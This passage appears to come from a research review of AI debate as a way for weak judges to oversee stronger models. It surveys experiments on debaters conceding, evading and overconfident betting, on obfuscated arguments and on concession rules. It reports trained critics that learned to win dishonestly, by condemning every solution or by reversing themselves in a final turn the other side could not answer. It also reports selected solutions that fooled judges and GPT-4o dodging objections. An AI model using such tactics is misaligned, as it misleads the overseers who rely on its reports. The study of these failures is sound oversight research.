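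Whether an answer was true mattered mainly when advocates argued against their own answers. When they defended an answer they had originally rejected, they succeeded 74% of the time if it was true but only 26% of the time if it was false. Disbelief alone did not make these people less persuasive, which is another reason to doubt that it explains the win rates in debates between models.

### Evasion on an uncomfortable side

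On opinion questions, no calculation forces a defender to concede. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in the UK hold spoken conversations of about ten minutes with GPT-4o on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In two groups, the model was told to maintain one of these positions "if tenable", and in a third it had no assigned stance. A fourth group recorded their views without talking to the model.

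The third group, in which GPT-4o had no assigned stance, gives some indication of the model's prior belief. GPT-4o moved people in that group slightly towards "not far enough", so it probably would not have chosen to argue "too far".

| | No assigned stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the model introduced evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations in which it engaged with the person's reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |
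| Change in opinion on an 11-point scale, relative to no conversation | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 0.38 towards "too far" |

When it argued for "too far", the model hedged in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two groups. It changed the subject to dodge an argument in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%. The contrast was sharpest with people who disagreed with it. The model engaged with the reasons of only 24.5% of these opponents when it defended "too far", compared with 82.7% when it defended "not far enough". When it defended "too far" to people who already agreed, it engaged with the reasons of 91.7% of them. Disagreement made the model evasive only when it was defending the side it seemed less inclined to take.

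Towards the end of the "too far" conversations, the model's wording also moved closer to the other person's, though few conversations lasted long enough to be certain of this. An instruction to hold a position "if tenable" permits some retreat, so a model that hedged may have been following its prompt. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation: widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be scarcer. They tested one topic and one model, which has since been retired.

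The evasive side, which was told to argue "not far enough", still persuaded people. It moved opinions by 0.59 points compared with conversations that had no assigned stance, while the side told to argue "too far" moved them by 0.75. People rated the model as about equally persuasive in all three groups. Someone who judges a defender only by its effect on an audience could therefore miss that it had stopped answering objections.

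### Movement towards the other person

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4o, but looked for changes in its position. They assigned it the side opposite each participant's on one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. The model and the participant then argued in writing for at least ten minutes. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to rate its agreement with the claim based on the conversation and compared this rating with its starting position.

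The model's position moved by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, and by 1.48 when it also had personal details about the participant. Participants in these two groups moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points, not much more than the 0.75 points for people who had only read a static statement. The model moved more than the participant in 90 of the 166 conversations, but the two sides exchanged positions in only one of these. In most cases, the model drifted towards the middle without reversing its position.

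Some of this movement could have occurred without the other person's influence. The model started near one end of the scale, so almost any change in its rating would bring it closer to the other person's. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the rating also moved when the model argued the same position to someone who agreed with it, or wrote several messages with no reply.

They also labelled the participants' messages by type of appeal and checked whether the model changed its stance in its next message. It did so after 41% of messages with a logical argument, 40% with an emotional appeal and 40% with a personal story. If the model had been weighing reasons, logical arguments should have changed its stance more often than the other appeals. The similar rates suggest that it was partly responding to disagreement itself.

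The two studies may describe the same behaviour in different ways. A model that hedges, changes the subject and stops answering objections makes a weaker case for its side, so a rating based on the transcript will tend to be closer to neutral. The results of Frantzi and colleagues also raise the question of whether GPT-4o was yielding to the participant or returning to its own opinion. Jiang and colleagues assigned sides according to the participant's view, not the model's, so GPT-4o must have agreed with some of its assigned positions on the 50 topics and disagreed with others. Averaging the results for both groups hides which of the two was happening.

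### From people to model opponents

These conversations would differ in several ways if the opponent were a model. The human participants hardly changed their positions, so GPT-4o was adapting to an opponent whose view was nearly fixed, whereas two models can both soften theirs, as many of Ko and Geiping's pairs did. People also write less. In the sourdough experiments, human advocates' messages had a median length of 56 characters, about a quarter of the model's. A model critic with 200 words per turn is more likely to work through the calculation that disproves a false claim, so such claims should fail sooner in debates between models.

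Social pressure may carry over less well to debates between models. Training that rewards a model for pleasing users could make it defer to people in particular, and describing the other side as a debate opponent in the prompt may weaken that habit. The instructions were also looser in the conversations about opinions than in a typical debate. Neither "if tenable" nor a casual chat requires persistence as a debate before a judge does, and GPT-5 held its position against people every time when it was told to argue for a particular answer.

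Evasion is the pattern most likely to carry over to debates between models, because it depended on which side the model was defending as well as on whether the person disagreed. To measure how much evasion depends on the opponent, researchers could give the same defending model the same objections twice, once as messages from a person and once as turns from a rival model, and count how many it answers each time.

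## A proposer and a critic before a weaker judge

A defender can hold its position throughout a debate and still lose. In the experiments below, the defender is a proposer that writes its own answer to a problem and then argues for it. A critic reviews the answer, and a judge, usually a weaker model, decides whether the answer is right. Critics might have an advantage in this setup even if proposers never abandon their answers.

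### One flaw is enough

Suppose a defender's case is a chain of n steps, and its conclusion follows only if every step is sound. If each step is sound with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain is sound with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, a ten-step chain is sound about 60% of the time and a twenty-step chain about 36%. The critic needs to break only one step, so in the twenty-step case it has a real flaw to attack about 64% of the time.

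This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that the defender needs every one. If the steps tend to fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same reading of the question, the chain is more likely to be sound than calculated. In the extreme case, where either every step is sound or none is, the chain is sound 95% of the time, whatever its length. A defender with two separate ten-step arguments, either of which would be enough, has at least one sound argument about 84% of the time. Even a defender whose conclusion is correct can lose this way, because a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

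The critic must also find the flaw and get the judge to see it. Let d be the chance that it does so when a flaw exists, and f the chance that it persuades the judge of a flaw that does not exist. The critic then wins with probability

(1 − pⁿ)d + pⁿf.

In the ten-step case, a critic with d = 0.5 and f = 0.05 wins 23% of the time. A critic with d = 1 and f = 0.3 wins 58%, but 18 of those percentage points come from misleading the judge. A high win rate could therefore mean that critics are good at finding errors or at inventing them.

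### Lying against refuting

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on a different asymmetry, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This favours the honest side in either role. The critic can refute a wrong proposal, but if the proposal is right, the critic has to invent a flaw, which the proposer can then refute.

One of their examples shows how an honest defender can survive a very long argument. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge checks for primality. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes 20 splits. An honest Alice cannot lose, even though she needs every count to be right,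 as in the one-flaw situation, because her count is correct for whichever half Bob challenges.

### When the critic cannot find the flaw

A dishonest Alice loses that game only because Bob can work out which half contains the error. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

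Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number known to be composite, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can show with a fast test that RSA-2048 is composite, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which one.

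A critic who knows that a claim is false but has to guess where the flaw is will almost always lose. Suppose the defender splits the claim into ten parts, only one of them false, and then splits whichever part the critic challenges into ten more. The critic would guess the false part three times in a row in only 1 debate out of 1,000.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. In both cases, one debater thinks the argument is probably sound, the other thinks it has a flaw somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. In honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. They conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that only many flaws would make them fail.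 *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out the whole argument is often impossible, because the version a person can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version an AI can check is short.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by giving the critic a different job. The defender, or prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The critic, or estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. A prover that named the right direction gains in proportion to the estimator's error, and one that named the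 wrong direction loses.

Suppose the prover has split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. The prover picks one and argues that 0.9 is too low, and the judge checks it. The prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. In an honest argument, where all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the estimator still gives each a probability of 0.9, so the prover gains 0.1 every time.

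The new rules make life harder for some honest defenders, because the estimator can sink a delicate argument by expressing mild doubt about many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4, because a fair number of them can be flawed without changing the majority. For a chain in which every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. With twenty steps that each have a 5% chance of failing, the bound on the conclusion's chance of failing is 100%, and the actual chance is that high if no two steps ever fail together. If the steps fail independently, the chance is 64%.

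The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/160,000 for the twenty-step chain. True claims that have only fragile arguments may be rejected outright, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as erring on the side of safety. The critic therefore still has an advantage against long chains, and it no longer has to find the flaw to use that advantage.

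The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That term is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each claim has to split into only a few parts. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in how the first version of the proof defined stability. The theorem concerns idealised players, so it is still unknown whether language models trained under these rules would behave as it predicts.

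### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simpler arrangement on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The proposer writes a solution. The critic reads it and says whether it agrees and why. Each side then makes two speeches, and both write at the same time, so neither has the advantage of speaking second. The judge sees everything and rules on the solution, which the researchers check against hidden tests or the correct grid.

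They compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks. They also used two shorter formats, one in which the judge saw only the solution and one in which the judge also saw the critic's opening.

The critic could choose its side but not change it later. It could win by agreeing with a correct solution, so it had no reason to attack every solution. That makes it more like a reviewer than like the critics in earlier experiments, which were instructed to oppose.

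The main score, macro-F1, treats right and wrong solutions as equally important. If A is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, R the number of wrong ones it rejects, and E the number of errors of either kind, then

macro-F1 = ½ × [2A/(2A + E) + 2R/(2R + E)].

A judge that accepted everything when 60.8% of solutions were right would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

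In the table, the two columns with arrows show how shares of all questions change from consultancy to debate. The last column is calculated from Elasky and colleagues' counts of critics' stances.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Critic's objections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 97% |
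| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 67% |

In the first three pairings, judges accepted far fewer wrong solutions after a debate than after consultancy, and they did not reject more correct ones. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's solutions were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly six in ten of these after consultancy and one in three after a debate.

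This is a desirable way for critics to prevail. If verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting a wrong solution rewards the proposer for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward it had earned. These critics also won for the right reason, since most of their objections were justified. They were free to agree with the proposer, and when they objected, they were justified 85% of the time against the larger Qwen model and 97% against Gemini. A critic that attacked every solution would have been justified 26% and 38% of the time, respectively.

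The critic sometimes helped the proposer instead. Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's opening made it 33.3 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution and 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. In the Gemini and larger Qwen pairings, adding the opening mainly made the judges less likely to accept wrong solutions, by 20.5 and 35.0 points respectively.

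### Why some judges gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the other two. We can't tell from five pairings which condition matters more.

Two transcripts illustrate the second condition. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge reran the supplied examples and one trivial case, then passed the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. For three nodes, the program would accept a total of 3 or 4, although the smallest possible is 5. The judge then wrote its own failing input and rejected the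 program.

In one debate between gpt-oss models, the critic correctly noted that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases, compared with 16% to 31% when there was a critic.

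Stronger judges gain less from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts to a judge the same size as the debaters, the gain fell from 0.140 to 0.033. With a simpler judge prompt as well, the gain was 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero. Debate scores hardly changed, but consultancy scores rose because the stronger judge could spot more errors alone.

A later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds three pairings on mathematics, for a total of eight, and counts gains from debate in five. One of those gains is doubtful because the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after a debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The critic had only undone the harm from the proposer's advocacy. Debate clearly improved on showing the judge the solution alone in four of the eight pairings.

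The write-up also weakens the claim that successful judges check for themselves. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The cases that mislead a critic are probably harder, which explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's view without checking it.

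One commenter objected that this was a grader with extra scaffolding, not adversarial debate. The objection is fair when it comes to assigned positions. The experiment shows that a weak judge benefits from a competent reviewer who is free to agree. It doesn't show how the judge would do with a critic instructed to attack.

An earlier experiment with two proposers had a much worse result. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that on a coding benchmark, judges endorsed 90% of wrong solutions after a debate between two GPT-5-mini proposers, compared with 39% after consultancy. The later paper attributes the inflated rate to faulty tests and specifications. One task asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine entries. Both debaters wrote programs that correctly produced ten, and the judge accepted them. The test failed both programs, so the judge's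 verdict was also scored as wrong.

### More turns for the defender

If a defender loses because it had too little chance to answer, extra turns should help it. Elasky and colleagues tested this by removing both rounds of speeches, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. For Gemini, one of 120 verdicts changed. On code, a full debate with the larger Qwen models cost nearly three times as much as the version without speeches.

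The speeches did sway the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections out of 988 questions. The proposer therefore won more often, although it was right no more often than before. After the speeches, the judge accepted a wrong solution on 14.9% of all questions, up from 11.1%, and rejected a right one on 7.5%, down from 11.4%.

The critic also spoke in those rounds, so this does not isolate the effect of the defender's turns. Comparing consultancy with the solution alone comes closer, since only the proposer's speeches differ. On the puzzles, these speeches made the judge more likely to accept both right and wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash's rejections of right solutions fell from 10.8% of questions to 0.8%, while its acceptances of wrong ones rose from 13.3% to 18.3%. For Opus 4.5, rejections of right solutions fell from 21.0% to 2.5%,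 and acceptances of wrong ones rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

Extra turns may help more when the critic has to attack. When the critic could agree, a proposer with a correct solution usually had no objection to answer. A critic that must always object will also object to correct solutions, and the judge may then need the proposer's reply.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

Experiments by Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate as a training method, fit this explanation. The prompts forbade the critic from admitting that a solution was correct and the proposer from admitting that it was wrong. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

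Training debaters is expensive, so the researchers approximated it by best-of-n selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a probability that the solution was right. Best-of-n selection means drawing n items from the pool and keeping the one that scores best for its author. If r is an item's rank among N, with N the best, its chance of selection is

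(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has about an 18% chance of being picked, compared with 2% under random selection. The critic selects critiques that lower the judge's score, and the proposer selects solutions that still score well after criticism. The researchers separately tracked how often the proposer won and how often its selected solution was correct.

Optimising the proposer against the judge alone generally raised its win rate by more than 20 percentage points. Its accuracy also rose by about 20 points on the puzzles, but fell on the programming problems because selection favoured solutions that fooled the judge. Adding an ordinary critic lowered the proposer's win rate on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, and made its selected solutions correct more often.

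Optimising the critic as well made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. The judge scored the selected critiques as more damaging, but on average they were no better at separating right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers stress that their method could miss a small benefit because they tested so few questions. In a follow-up analysis in the comments, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

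Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, they raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the extra turn helped the proposer win with bad proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think before it answered worked better on those tasks than adding debate rounds.

The programming transcripts also show how important it is to find a concrete flaw. One problem asked how many random steps a walker needs on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer guessed a formula from a single example. For a network with a centre and two outer points, the formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. The first step from the centre always reaches one outer point. Every two steps after that have an even chance of reaching the other, so reaching it takes 4 more steps on average.

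A weak critic miscalculated the answer as 6, found that the formula matched, and raised only general doubts instead. The judge still gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic miscalculated the answer as 4 and called the mismatch decisive, and the judge gave the proposer a 0% chance. Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on that input, but the critic persuaded the judge with an incorrect value.

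On another problem, even the strongest critic failed. It suspected, plausibly, that the program's search method could skip the best value, and tried two sets of numbers, but calculated that the program handled both correctly. The critic was in much the same position as one facing an obfuscated argument, although nobody had designed this solution to hide its error.

Elasky and Nakasako had already tried selecting speeches while leaving the solutions fixed. With GPT-5 models on ARC-AGI puzzles and a single proposer, choosing the best of four speeches raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debates but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. On the coding benchmark, selection slightly favoured consultancy. Better speeches may therefore help the judge on hard tasks even when better critiques do little to improve the solutions, as in Arcadia Alignment's results.

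### Training both sides

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely, and can therefore produce behaviour that was previously very rare, whereas best-of-n selection can only pick from what the model already writes. In one small experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debates, and its verdicts supplied the rewards. One version of the debate had only a solution and a critique, while the other added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

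The proposer's accuracy on new questions rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate led to higher final accuracy than training on the judge's view of the solution alone, but lower than training on the correct answers. With a judge as strong as the debaters, all the methods reached similar accuracy. Each result comes from a single run, so the ranking could change if the experiments were repeated.

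The critics, meanwhile, learned to win dishonestly by condemning every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version, the critic learned to call the solution correct in its first reply and then denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same trend appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

The proposer could still improve because the training method compared each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same question. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The proposer loses most of its debates, but a right solution is four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. That signal would disappear if the critic persuaded the judge to reject every solution.

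## Rules that forbid, penalise or restrict concession

Debate designers can also keep a defender on its side with rules that forbid concession, penalise it, or limit when a debater may concede. But most researchers who use such rules haven't run the same debates without them, so they can't tell whether a defender held its position because of the rule.

| Rule | What happens to a speaker that gives way | Compared with a version without the rule? |
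|---|---|---|
| Unanswered arguments count as conceded | It loses the point | No |
| Debaters must not concede | It has broken its instructions, with no further penalty | No |
| A record shows what each side has committed itself to | It loses if it withdraws its first claim | No |
| A change of answer needs a better stated reason | Nothing, if it has such a reason | Only as part of a larger set of changes |
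| Members of a jury must agree | It has followed the rule | Yes |
| Prompts set how agreeable debaters are | Nothing | Yes, at several levels |

### Penalties for dropped arguments

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They adapted six motions from a schools debating championship, including one on whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. The defender proposed the motion and the critic opposed it.

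The prompts told both sides how a judge would score them. An unanswered argument counted as conceded, and a late answer counted for less. A debater that shifted or contradicted its own arguments lost credibility. In rebuttals, debaters had to quote the exact claim they were attacking.

Under these rules, a defender risks a penalty for ignoring an objection, as GPT-4o often did when it argued that feminism had gone too far. Reversing position is also penalised. But the penalty for shifting also applies to a defender that corrects a mistake or drops a weak argument to protect a strong one, as good debaters do. The closing-speech template left some room for this, since each side was asked to explain why any lost points did not undermine its case.

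Counting unanswered arguments as conceded can also favour whichever side raises more of them. Suppose each side has 200 words, an objection takes 20 and a proper answer takes 50. The critic can raise ten objections but the defender can answer only four, and so concedes the other six whatever their merit. Prasad and Nguyen's format limited this problem because opening speeches contained two or three arguments and the rebuttal template had room for three replies.

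The jury's prompt set a milder rule than the one the debaters had read. Judges had to assess how strong a dropped argument was and then consider how much the missing reply mattered. The six model judges, two copies each of three models, gave the opposition 43 of the 60 debates (71.7%). If neither side had an advantage, the opposition would win at least 43 of 60 debates less than 0.1% of the time.

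Critics won more often even though the rules pushed both sides to hold firm. But Prasad and Nguyen consider the jury unreliable, because only 38.3% of its verdicts were unanimous. The judges' prompt also lists the opposition's speech second in every round. If the transcript followed the same order, the opposition had the last word, which Liu and colleagues found to be an advantage with the judges they tested. Most of the motions also proposed replacing an existing arrangement, which may be harder to argue for than keeping it.

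### Confidence that rises on both sides

After each speech, every debater privately bet on its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The table shows the average bets.

| Opponent | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy of itself, with the prompt stating that its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

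Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%. After the closing speeches in 60 debates between different models, the estimates added up to about 167%. In 37 of those debates, both sides put their chances above 75%.

The debates between copies rule out the explanation that each model knew it was the stronger debater. Even if one side of a motion is easier to argue, so that one copy should bet more than 50% and the other less, the average should still be 50%. Telling the models this figure brought their opening bets to about 50%, but the bets rose again once the debate began.

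The rise in the average bet is evidence against a general tendency to yield, because a debater's bets should fall if it is being won over. The averages combine defenders and critics, so critics could have produced most of the rise. If every critic had finished at 100%, the defenders would have averaged about 67%, below the overall opening average. But in at least 37 of the 60 debates, the defender finished above 75%, so most defenders did not expect to lose.

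Against other models, Gemma 3 27B's average bet rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 65.4% to 64.0%.

A bet is a defender's forecast of the verdict. It doesn't measure concessions or drift, so high confidence doesn't mean that the defender is holding its position well. A defender could become more confident by narrowing its claim to something easier to defend, or by failing to notice that an objection was good. The defenders in these debates lost most of the verdicts despite their high bets.

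The speech templates may also have inflated the bets. The rebuttal template included sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", and the closing template called for a clear reason to vote for the speaker's side, so the models bet just after writing out why they should win. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to consider why the opponent could win, the average bet rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the other experiments. Much of the larger rise elsewhere may come from thinking about only one side.

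In one study, American college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, so some overconfidence may be normal for anyone assigned a side. Every debate in the experiment with language models used the same scoring rules, so the effect of those rules on confidence is unknown.

### Orders not to concede

The simplest rule forbids concession. This can fail on its own, since Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded after being told not to. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* put the ban in the standing instructions and repeated it in every request for an argument: "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement."

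A debater can obey this ban and still drift from its position, so the researchers also gave each one a broad stance to go with its specific statement. They told it to argue from that stance throughout, even against its own knowledge. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up expressing the same view in different words.

In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research into such flights and then lost interest. The second rule prevented the debater with the false statement from accepting that Concorde carried passengers and arguing only about American priorities. That debater instead had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the opening round, it wrote, "You cannot ban something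 that doesn't functionally exist," while its opponent cited Concorde's commercial service.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 such pairs of statements on ten subjects, including nuclear fusion and quantum computers. They wrote at the same time, for three rounds of up to 100 words each. Each human judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again.

Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right before and 53 (57.6%) were right after. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, which was also forbidden to concede but had no opponent. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, but their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

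The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Someone guessing at random would also get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be chance), and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma picked the true statement 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first on the page but only 27.3% when it came second, so a defender gains little from holding firm before such a judge.

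None of this shows whether the ban worked, because the researchers ran no debates without it and don't report how often debaters broke it. The judges' accuracy doesn't show this either, because a ban that worked could lower accuracy by removing concessions that give the answer away, while making the debate a better test of the arguments.

The prewritten confirmation that Khan and colleagues used is still the best evidence that this kind of instruction helps. GPT-5's record against people suggests that newer models may need less help.

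### Requiring a jury to agree

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested the opposite rule, a requirement to agree, on judges. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and discussed it for three rounds. Each copy's prompt gave it a true or false belief about the general subject, which it could revise if it had strong reasons. Some panels had to finish in agreement and others did not.

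| Judge's position after reading the debate | Switched when agreement was optional | Switched when agreement was required |
|---|---|---|
| In the minority | 25.1% | 53.8% |
| In the majority | 8.2% | 5.1% |

The requirement roughly doubled the rate at which outnumbered judges conceded. It also seemed to make the panels less accurate. The majority was right in 49.0% of panels before the discussion, and the agreed answer was right in 44.0% afterwards. The researchers counted as wrong the 4.1% of panels that never agreed, which could account for most of that drop.

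This supports the suspicion that prompts asking for synthesis, like those in Cox's debates, can produce concessions by themselves. The comparison is inexact because a defender facing a single critic isn't outnumbered. Judges also don't have to argue for a side, so they can switch without failing at their task.

### Records of commitments

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed dialogue games with stricter rules, which specify the moves a speaker may make and what each move commits the speaker to. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had models and people play one of these games, based on a system Henry Prakken published in 2006.

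Each speaker has a commitment record, a public list of the statements it has asserted or accepted. The six moves are making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking for the other side's view, conceding and retracting. Claims, reasons and conceded statements go on the speaker's own record, and retracting a statement removes it. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's first claim or retracting its own.

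The earlier example of free buses shows how this works over three moves.

| Move | Defender's record afterwards | Replies open to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The defender claims that buses should be free for everyone | Buses should be free for everyone | Ask why, claim the opposite, ask for the defender's view, or concede |
| The critic asks why | No change | Give a reason, make a supporting claim, or retract |
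| The defender says that buses should be free since boarding would be faster | Buses should be free for everyone; boarding would be faster | Ask why boarding would be faster, ask for the defender's view on it, or concede it |

The game separates conceding a point from conceding the whole case. If the critic now concedes that boarding would be faster, that statement goes on the critic's record, but the game continues because the critic has accepted only a reason for the defender's first claim, not the claim itself. The defender could likewise retract this reason later and offer another without losing.

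A commitment record also makes drift easier to catch. In the original example, the defender stopped arguing for free buses for everyone without saying so. In the game, its claim would still be on record, so the critic could ask why again. The rules would not let the defender change the subject, so it would have to support the claim or retract it and lose.

This system depends on accurate labels. The speakers write ordinary sentences, so Robinson and colleagues use a language model to label each sentence as one of the six moves and update the records. If the model mislabels a polite acknowledgement as a concession, a defender can lose a claim it did not concede.

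The study consisted of 192 debates about the role of government in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The players were 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, and each argued from the left or the right. A debate was a draw if it went past 40 turns, or if it involved a student and had no winner after 30 minutes.

Readers who compared excerpts found all nine systems more persuasive than any of the students. But in the game, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. One version of GPT-4o, which could look up examples of political arguments, ranked first with readers but thirteenth in the game.

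The game ranking may reflect persistence more than the logical strength that Robinson and colleagues take it to measure. A player can lose only by giving up its first claim or accepting its opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win. A player that did neither would earn at least half a point in every debate, however bad its arguments. The systems may have ranked below the best students because they gave up their claims more readily or because they won fewer concessions. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that each model decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a model that was slow to recognise its own concessions would rank too high.

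Every debate used the rules of the game, so there is no comparison with free debate. The closest comparison is between two ways of applying the rules. The simpler systems were given the rules in their prompts. In the more complex ones, a separate component determined which replies were permitted, other components drafted sentences for each, and another chose the most persuasive. Grok 3 rose from twelfth place to third with the more complex system, but GPT-4o fell from fourth to eleventh and Mistral Medium from second to eighth.

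The complex systems drafted concessions and retractions whenever the rules allowed them, which may have made it easier to give way, but the instructions for the final choice described those two moves as the least persuasive. The two kinds of system differ in too many ways for the rankings to show whether stricter enforcement helps.

### Changing an answer only for a better reason

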